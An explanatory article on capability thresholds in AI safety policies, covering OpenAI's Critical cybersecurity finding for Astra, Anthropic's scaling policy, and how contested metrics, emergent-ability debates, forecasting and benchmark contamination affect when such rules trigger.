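# Policy thresholds built on contested capability measurements

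## What a capability threshold is and what it triggers

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which a rule, safeguard or review takes effect. AI developers have written such thresholds into their safety policies since 2023, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have since based rules on them. The developer commits in advance to having certain protections in place if a model can do something dangerous. Determining whether it can requires measuring its abilities, and people often contest those measurements.

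One of OpenAI's capability thresholds took effect in August 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a stated goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based the finding on a few days of internal test results and on expert assessments.

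At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it must have them while it is still developing the model, so the finding had immediate effects. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and it began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. It had also halted reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed these measures both to the threshold and to a security incident in the same period involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts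 AI models, without separating their effects.

On 1 September, after further testing, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. The evidence included more than benchmark scores. The software news site InfoQ reported in *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) that the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating-system kernel during expert-led testing and built working exploits.

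Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls promises of this form "conditional, or if-then, commitments" in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its announcement of the policy's third version. They let a developer put off paying for strong, expensive safeguards until a model needs them. A condition set in advance is also harder to argue away once a valuable model is ready for release. But people must be able to observe whether the condition has been met.

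### From a feared harm to a consequence

Several steps lie between a harm and the safeguard against it, and the process can fail at any of them. Someone names a harm, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid, and works out what a model would have to be able to do to cause it. That ability is the construct, and a test score stands in for it. Testers then choose a test and a metric, which is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score. The trigger is the observable condition, such as a score or an expert judgment, that people take to show that the model has reached the threshold. Meeting that condition brings the consequence, such as a safeguard.

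Problems can arise in the step from harm to construct. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, criticised the first version of Anthropic's policy for defining a catastrophe as something that one AI model directly causes. Attackers might combine several models, each below the threshold, to do what none could do alone. The wording of a construct can also be ambiguous. In early 2026, Anthropic had a threshold for AI that would compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. These differ because doubling research input need not double progress. In April, Anthropic settled on the pace of progress, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

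The step from construct to test raises the question of validity, the extent to which a measure reflects the construct. Kasirzadeh compares this to recidivism risk, which nobody can observe directly and which statisticians estimate from things like criminal history. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Testers can't safely try a model on the world's power grids, so they try it on a browser and a kernel and infer how it would perform on other systems. Success on targets like these is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks it. As Kasirzadeh points out about red-teaming (experts probing a model for dangerous behaviour), the result depends on the testers' skill and imagination, and they can never cover every input.

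A model's score depends partly on the metric. Suppose a model gets through four of the five defences around a target. It scores zero under an all-or-nothing metric and 80% with partial credit. The same model may also score higher if it saw the tasks in training, or lower if the testers gave it poor tools and little time.

Someone then has to decide what score is enough, and companies differ considerably in how they do this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds for flexibility. Outsiders can check a numerical threshold more easily, but the company has to explain why it chose that number and not one ten points higher. Qualitative thresholds raise a concern about reliability, because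 another assessor might not reach the same result.

A policy can attach the wrong consequence to a sound trigger. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had set, did not call for those safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reaching that level would now prompt further testing and faster preparation of safeguards. A model can also cross a warning threshold while its risk is low. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

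### Capability, compute and risk thresholds

A rule could take effect at a threshold based on something other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compared the options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

A compute threshold is a trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can count operations fairly easily, and models trained with more of them have generally been more capable. But the link is loose, because better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and a large model may have only harmless abilities. The Forum regards compute as, at best, a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

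A risk threshold applies to the harm itself, limiting how likely a given amount of damage may be. Aviation regulators, for example, set an accepted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do so because they have long records of flights and understand well how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such record. They would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, which is a moral and political question as much as a technical one.

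Capability is closer to the harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk, and the Forum gives this as the reason capability thresholds became the most common kind. METR found them in nine of the twelve company policies it examined. The Forum's members wrote many of those policies, so this is partly the developers' own account of their choice. The reasoning seems right, but it shows only that capability is easier to measure than risk, not that it can be measured well. Capability thresholds also leave out how people will use a model once it is released. Meta tried to address this with outcome-based thresholds, which test whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a specified threat scenario.

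### How current frameworks use thresholds

The table compares three company frameworks with two public ones, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as the latest on 2 December 2026. OpenAI applied its framework to Astra in September, though it had announced in August that it would revise the framework. The entries for Google DeepMind, the EU and California follow the texts METR quoted in December 2025.

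| Framework | Form of the threshold | What the developer must or plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026) | Four descriptions: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI able to commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, automated research | Keep up set protections against weapons misuse; report on capabilities and monitoring; add security projects and outside review for automated research |
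| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 (April 2025) | High and Critical levels in three areas | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0 | "Critical Capability Levels": the minimum abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path | Protect the model's weights and limit its deployment; halt under stated conditions |
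| EU Code of Practice, Measure 4.1 | The developer's own risk tiers, defined in terms of capabilities | Make the tiers measurable, with at least one that the model has not reached |
| California, SB 53 | The developer's own thresholds for catastrophic risk | Publish a framework that defines and assesses them, and comply with it |

In the Anthropic row, the right-hand column lists only what the company will do regardless of its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy separates these commitments from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and since a rewrite of the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has not promised to follow them alone.

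Neither public framework in the table specifies a dangerous level of capability. Training compute helps determine which models the rules cover, and the companies then set the capability thresholds. A developer in California is therefore legally required to comply with a threshold it wrote, using tests it chose. OpenAI keeps compute and capability thresholds in separate documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal requirements and depends on the compute numbers in the law, while its *Preparedness Framework* does not.

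None of the OpenAI or Anthropic thresholds above specifies a test score that counts as crossing it. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument instead. It concedes that developers could differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

### False alarms, misses and the rule-out standard

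A measurement error can trigger a rule when the ability is absent (a false alarm) or leave it untriggered when the ability is present (a miss).

A hypothetical rule takes effect when a model solves at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks. In the long run, a dangerous model would solve 60% of such tasks and a harmless one 50%, but chance affects the score on any one test. If each task is an independent try, the dangerous model will score below 60 about 46% of the time, and the rule won't apply to it. The harmless model will reach 60 only about 3% of the time.

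Lowering the trigger to 52 reduces misses to about 4% but raises false alarms to 38%. The eight points between the trigger and the feared level of 60 are a safety margin, a gap left to allow for error. Whoever sets the trigger is deciding which mistake to make more often, and statistics can't determine which mistake is worse.

A rule-out standard makes that decision explicit. The rule takes effect unless the developer can show that the ability is absent. In the example, a score of 55 would not be enough to avoid the safeguards, since a dangerous model could easily get it by bad luck. OpenAI acted on this standard in August, when it tightened its controls because it could not rule the ability out. It concluded 25 days later that the ability was there. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, had a similar rule. A model could go ahead under the existing safeguards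 if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, it needed stronger safeguards.

The standard gets harder to apply as models improve. A weak model fails a test so badly that no argument is needed. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and took more subjective assessment than it would like. It also published a report on the model's sabotage risks so that it would not rely on that judgment alone. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, proposing structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it describes the rigour of aviation or nuclear safety cases as an aspiration.

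### Good enough for research, too weak for a rule

A test can be useful to scientists and still be a poor basis for a rule. Suppose it understates every model's ability by ten points. Researchers can still rank the models and chart their progress, because the error is the same for all of them. But a threshold depends on the absolute level, so a rule that triggers at 60 would miss every model whose true level is between 60 and 70.

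Researchers can also publish a wide margin of error and wait for better data, but a company with a finished model has to decide whether it crosses the threshold, and may lose weeks of training depending on the answer. Kasirzadeh warns that without a clear justification for the numbers, developers who want to avoid scrutiny can argue for a threshold that exempts their own system.

A rule also works best with a test that everyone knows in advance, while researchers want the newest and most accurate one. In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests beforehand because its best tests were changing too often for its board to approve each of them. It also thought that fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. In the same revision, it dropped a fixed sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the gap between current models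 and a threshold should be. Researchers can report that uncertainty as an ordinary finding, but it leaves people writing a rule with no basis for choosing the safety margin they need.

Most disputes over a trigger begin with the metric, contamination or elicitation. The same answers can look like a sudden leap in ability under one metric and a slow climb under another. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises the model's score without giving it the ability being tested. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance, and testers who do too little of it can mistake a capable model for a weak one. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

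## Sudden jumps in ability and the choice of metric

The dispute over metrics grew out of a claim that language models gain some abilities without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones did well. Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. A trend line drawn through the small models' scores would not have predicted the larger models' scores.

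The best-known example of a sudden jump is in arithmetic. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the jump at 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 operations.

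The Word in Context test asks a model to judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design was the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same design, with about eight times as much compute, and it beat chance. Safety testers would have been wrong to conclude from GPT-3's failure that the next model would fail too.

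An ability could appear at different sizes in different model families. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large did not.

A year later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used these findings to argue for regulation. It described three problems that set advanced AI apart from other software. The first, the "unexpected capabilities problem", is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and developers can fail to notice them. As evidence, the paper cited sudden improvements at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. If developers can't foresee an ability, they have to test for it before release, and regulators have to choose which models to cover before anyone knows what those models can do.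 One option in the paper was to cover every broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The paper also supported the worry with two points that don't depend on jumps. A general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all, and users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, such as asking it to reason step by step or giving it a calculator. But the claim about jumps reached a wider public. According to CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, journalists and members of Congress took up the subject of emergent abilities, often with some confusion about what the term meant.

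### How steady improvement becomes a jump

Wei and colleagues had already noted that a metric that gives credit only for a perfect answer can make gradual progress look sudden. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models improved on a finer measure while their scores stayed near chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, modeled this possibility mathematically and tested the model's predictions.

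A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, so a model that was certain and right has a loss of zero. As models grow, their average loss falls along a smooth curve, which the paper gives as loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative.

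The probability of getting a single token right is p = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as loss falls. An exact-match metric gives a point only if all K tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the model earns that point with probability p^K. The expected number of wrong tokens is K(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

The table works this out for an answer of 20 tokens, with a hypothetical rule that takes effect at a score of 50%.

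| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 | Exact match (p^20) | 50% trigger on share of tokens right | 50% trigger on exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% | Fires | Does not fire |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% | Fires | Does not fire |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% | Fires | Does not fire |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% | Fires | Does not fire |
| 0.966 | 0.7 | 50% | Fires | Fires |
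| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% | Fires | Fires |

Between p = 0.80 and p = 0.90, the model halves its errors and its exact-match score rises by 11 points. Between p = 0.95 and p = 0.99, the score rises by 46 points. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would conclude that the model had suddenly gone from hardly being able to do the task to usually succeeding.

The trigger based on the share of correct tokens takes effect at p = 0.50, when the model gets a whole answer right about once in a million tries. The trigger based on exact match takes effect when p reaches about 0.966. Between these points, the model's loss must fall by a factor of 20, the length of the answer in tokens. If loss halved with each tenfold increase in scale (a figure chosen only for illustration), scale would have to grow about 20,000-fold. Two rules that both specify "50%" on the same test could therefore take effect several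 generations of models apart.

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On a test with 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%. A model that gets 71% of tokens right will produce a perfect 20-token answer about once in a thousand tries, so nine times out of ten it will score zero on such a test, the same as a model with no ability at all.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

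Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested their explanation by having four GPT-3 models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the models showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer. The jump disappeared, and performance improved steadily with size. This is strong evidence because only the metric changed.

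"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports results on a larger test. Every model scored above chance on it, even under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. This matches the predicted accuracy of p^K, where p is the probability of getting one token right and K is the number of tokens in the answer.

For most other model families, they had only published results to work from. They found signs of emergence under at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and nothing otherwise.

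Multiple-choice questions are a harder case for the explanation, because the model only has to pick an option and there is no long answer to get wrong. Wei and colleagues had cited jumps on such tasks as a reason to think that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the pattern. But multiple-choice grading can also produce sudden jumps. The probability of the correct option can more than double without changing the grade, and then a slight further rise can take it past the leading wrong option and earn the full point. The jumps also disappeared when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which in the simplest case is the squared difference between the probability a model gave and the actual outcome.

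The final experiments in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" created jumps on purpose. In one, small networks learned to compress and rebuild photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Counting the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off instead produced a sharp jump. Other jumps appeared when image classifiers got credit only for labelling every image in a set correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but they are weaker evidence that a metric caused any particular jump in a language model.

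The paper also warns that some apparent jumps may be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, scored on around 40 metrics for around 10 families of models. The paper gives the number of combinations as about a million, though its own figures multiply to about 90,000. With either total, a few curves would probably look like jumps by luck.

### From "artefact" to "unfounded"

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo wrote that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. An opponent of capability thresholds could argue from their results that the jumps were artefacts and that rules written in fear of them therefore had no foundation. The researchers did not make this argument, and it needs several further premises, some much weaker than others.

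Some reported jumps vanish under a smoother metric, including those in GPT-3's arithmetic and in the LaMDA tasks that researchers rescored, but others do not. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei's reply to the critics, gives counterexamples. On a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss itself had a large kink that broke the earlier trend. On another task, several metrics that award partial credit still rose sharply at the same model size.

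The next step in the argument is that the ability itself grew smoothly. Whether it did depends on which ability is meant. The chance of getting a token right grew smoothly, but the chance of getting a sum right did not. As Wei put it, someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Anderljung and colleagues, who had read the criticism before they published, made the same point about self-driving cars, where the important measure is how often they crash. They also asked whether a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is less wrong if it is numerically close or if it results from a single mistaken operation. Different ways of scoring wrong answers produce different smooth curves, and so different forecasts.

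The argument assumes that smooth growth can be predicted, but the researchers found their smooth metrics after the large models existed. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the work does not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

A capability threshold marks a level of ability that would be dangerous however a model reached it, so the weakest premise is that thresholds exist because of sudden jumps. A model at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity would be just as dangerous if its predecessors had approached that level slowly. Sudden jumps were part of the evidence for the unexpected capabilities problem, and the finding about metrics weakens that part. But predictable progress would make thresholds easier to use, since developers could prepare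 safeguards in time.

### When one failed step ruins the attempt

An intrusion into a computer network might take 20 steps, where any mistake alerts the defenders and ends the attempt. The arithmetic is the same as for 20 tokens. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would average 18 out of 20 if testers tried it on each step separately, but it would complete the intrusion only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 82% of the time.

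Here the steep curve is the accurate one, because the harm comes from completed intrusions. A rule based on the share of steps would be misleading. A 50% threshold would take effect when the model had a one-in-a-million chance of success, which is a false alarm. Even a 90% threshold would mean only a 12% chance of success.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a general version of this point in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). He compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves disappear when the metric changes, but denies that this makes all emergent abilities a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a model to get a series of steps right, and one error can ruin the whole attempt. People may also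 not know how to break a task into simpler, predictable parts until something has solved it. So even an exact forecast of a model's loss may not show which new tasks it will solve.

Even for this intrusion, the all-or-nothing score is the right measure only if one failure ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds on about 1% of attempts. If attackers can start again unnoticed and each try is independent, that model has a 69% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries. A human partner who can repair a bad step also raises the chance of success. In both cases, a rule based on single-attempt exact match would take effect too late.

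The formula p^K also assumes that every step is equally hard. Suppose a model never fails on 19 of the 20 steps but gets the remaining one right only 10% of the time. Its average is 95.5% per step, so the formula gives a 40% chance of success, but the real chance is 10%. If a later model masters that one step, success goes from 10% to nearly 100% while the average rises by less than five points. This would be a real jump in ability, and testers who reported only the average would have seen little sign of it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that tokens are not independent and use independence as an approximation. The approximation seems good enough to explain the shape of a curve, but a poor basis for calculating the chance that a particular attack would succeed.

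### Can smooth measures predict what a model will do?

Wei wrote that a smooth measure would be very significant if people could use it to predict the exact-match score, but had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could. Researchers have since tested this in several ways, with mixed results.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. All three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper also worked on this one. For each question, the team measured how closely models' scores tracked their training compute at each stage of the calculation that turns probabilities into a grade.

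A set of science questions called ARC Challenge illustrates the pattern. When models were scored by the probability they gave the correct answer out of everything they might have written, scores on about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Comparing the correct answer only with the other answer options lowered that share to about 40%, and converting the result into right or wrong lowered it further.

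Predicting a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions requires predicting how it will spread probability over the wrong options as it grows, as well as how much it will give to the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly among the wrong options (0.2 each), but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. Shifts in how the model spreads this probability do not cancel out when researchers average over many questions.

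Switching to the Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 study, but it did not restore the lost link with compute in the 2024 study. The 2023 result therefore doesn't show that performance is predictable, because a smooth curve can still be hard to predict.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on attempts to predict task performance from pretraining loss. The expected straight-line relationship, after a suitable transformation, fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

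Researchers at Apple reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). They ran 130 training experiments on models of up to 17 billion parameters and scored the models on twelve benchmarks. A simple formula described the results, −log(accuracy) = A/C^α, where C is training compute and A and α are positive numbers fitted to each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the scores for guessing. The same form follows from p^K if loss follows a power law, because −log(p^K) is K times the loss. A longer answer then only makes A larger.

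Krajewski and colleagues used this formula to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit it. The average error was about two percentage points, but the error reached 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Predicting accuracy directly from compute also worked better than predicting loss first and then accuracy, because errors compounded across the two stages. They note that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's average result on a set of coding problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute, although performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

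The Apple researchers fitted their formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores varied too much. Their method can therefore predict how scores will grow once they have started to rise, but not when they will start, which is the more important forecast for a threshold on a dangerous ability.

Finer measures might help with the flat part of the curve before a jump. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often a model would solve a mathematics problem at least once in a given number of attempts. Forecasts from compute were reliable only if the largest model used to make them was within a factor of about 100 of the target model's compute. They also tried forecasting from the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution, which testers can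 measure even if the model never produces one. The relationship between this probability and the success rate stayed stable across a roughly 100,000-fold range of compute, but the forecasts based on it were no more accurate overall.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extended this idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They fed models worked solutions and recorded at each token how uncertain the model was and how highly it ranked the token that came next. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the crucial steps when shown them. Across 18 models and six hard reasoning benchmarks, rankings based on a combination of these measures had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' true order, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on ordinary text.

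Patel and colleagues also used early checkpoints of one model to forecast its accuracy after about 18 times as much training. Their typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But this test used ten fairly easy multiple-choice benchmarks and a single model with seven billion parameters. They did not show that they could forecast accuracy on hard reasoning problems, and they did not test agentic tasks. None of their measures worked best everywhere.

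*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that task performance remains difficult to extrapolate even with carefully constructed metrics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows simple trends in controlled experiments but frequently departs from them under realistic conditions, partly because developers train their models differently. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that pretraining loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stays the same. That condition also matters for rules that set limits on loss.

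So Wei's doubt in 2023 was too strong as a general claim about the future. People can now predict some scores quite well over a limited range, when they control the training and the model has begun to succeed at the task. But the studies with good forecasts used small models and ordinary benchmarks. None forecast the first appearance of a dangerous ability in a leading model, where the data change between generations and the task may take many steps.

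### Early warning and the level of danger

The debate should change how developers watch for an approaching threshold, but it gives them no reason to move the threshold. If the harm requires 20 successful steps in a row, the dangerous level is some rate of completing all 20, and that rate is just as dangerous if the underlying ability improved smoothly.

Smooth measures are useful well below that level, where the all-or-nothing score carries little information. Suppose testers run the 20-step intrusion 100 times on a model that gets each step right 80% of the time. There is nearly a one-in-three chance that all 100 attempts will fail, and testers could then mistake the model for harmless. If they test each step separately, they get 2,000 results, enough to estimate the average success rate per step to within about two points.

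They also get the warning much sooner. Suppose again that loss halves with each tenfold increase in scale, and that the rule takes effect when the model completes half of its attempts. A warning set ten points lower, at 40%, would leave the developer only a 2.5-fold increase in scale before the rule applies. A warning set where the model completes 90% of individual steps would leave about a 40-fold increase, and one set at 80% would leave nearly 500-fold. The exact numbers depend on the assumption about loss, but on a steep curve the next model can close a gap that looks large in percentage points.

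A rise in the smooth measure is a good reason to test more often and start preparing safeguards, but a low reading is a much weaker reason to skip the full test, because forecasts have often failed outside controlled conditions. Testers should also report results on the hardest steps separately, since a model held back by one step can improve very quickly once it masters that step.

A rule that relies on a score also has to specify how testers will calculate it. "50% on a hacking test" could mean half of the steps, half of the complete attacks, or at least one success in a hundred tries for half of the targets. The same model could reach 50% on one of these measures and fall short on another. The choice of metric should depend on how the harm would happen, including whether attackers can retry and whether people can fix the model's mistakes. Developers and regulators should agree on the metric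 before they see the results, because afterwards each side can find one that suits it. Capability indexes require the same caution, because the apparent speed of progress depends on the scale.

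## Tests that leaked into training data or became too easy

Even when everyone has agreed on a metric in advance, a model may score well because its training data included the questions. This contamination is often accidental, because developers train models on text from the internet, where people post many tests along with their answers.

Contamination comes in degrees, and in the plainest case the training data contain the exact test questions. Outsiders can check for this in Olmo 3, a language model whose makers publish its training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that the data for one stage of Olmo 3's training contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported the model's ZebraLogic scores, and has since fixed the error.

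Training data may instead contain a reworded version of the problem or a published solution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers from AIME, an American mathematics contest, remained in the training data after the company tried to remove them. On one problem, the model made a mistake and ended its working with the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but then gave the correct answer, 237, apparently from memory.

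In the loosest form of leakage, the developer trains a model on a test's format. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 on public questions from ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, and reported the model's score on questions kept out of training. That score is a fair measure of skill at these puzzles but a less reliable measure of the ability to reason about unfamiliar patterns, which the test is meant to assess.

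How much contamination matters for a threshold depends on the harm the threshold is meant to prevent. If attackers can do serious damage with a known method, a model that has memorised the method is dangerous. But OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to find unknown flaws, and remembering known flaws is poor evidence that it can.

### How testers look for leaks

Developers usually search their training data for text that overlaps with a test. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed documents containing five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. For longer tests, it removed documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with the test. It also removed documents with canary strings, distinctive markers that test makers add so that developers can exclude the material. Some AIME material got through because it was formatted differently.

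Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such searches miss. They searched a 1% sample of the text from Olmo 3's main training, and all the data from its later training, for passages close in meaning to questions from two programming tests. They then used a language model to judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question, and counted the example as a duplicate if so. They found duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and almost none of the MBPP ones.

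The figure for MBPP is less worrying than it sounds, because the test includes exercises such as flattening a nested list, which are common in programming lessons. Easier CodeForces problems were also more likely to have a duplicate than harder ones. A test of a rare and dangerous skill would probably have fewer duplicates, but checking for them would still require access to training data that most companies keep private.

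Outsiders can write a new test that closely matches the old one and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports doing this for the math problems in GSM8K. People wrote 1,205 new problems without help from AI, matching the originals in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When shown four old problems and one new one, reviewers identified the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Two models released before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, so the new problems were probably no harder.

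Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on them. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 scored 6% lower because contamination had exaggerated its ability, but it could still solve more than half of the new problems.

A newly written test can still miss some effects of leaked questions. In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues rewrote each of 125 problems from a reasoning test called MuSR in four ways and mixed the 500 results into a set of 10,000 training examples. Three small models trained on this set scored 10 to 11 points higher on 125 other MuSR problems than versions trained without the rewritten problems. The rewritten problems were a large share of the training set, at one example in 20, and one model's gap was partly due to the version trained without them getting worse during training.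 But the result suggests that training on disguised test questions can also raise scores on new questions of the same type. Zhang and colleagues had modelled their problems on GSM8K, so their comparison could detect memorised answers but not necessarily this kind of practice.

Testers can also compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ended. A sharp drop on the later questions suggests contamination, but those questions may be harder, and some will be reworded versions of older problems. The cutoff date can also be unclear. Anthropic gave May 2025 as the cutoff for the internet text used to train Opus 4.5, but gave no separate date for the training data from contractors, other companies and consenting users.

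### A coding test and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to write a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after engineers screened out faulty tasks, and AI companies adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives flawed grading and contamination as the reasons.

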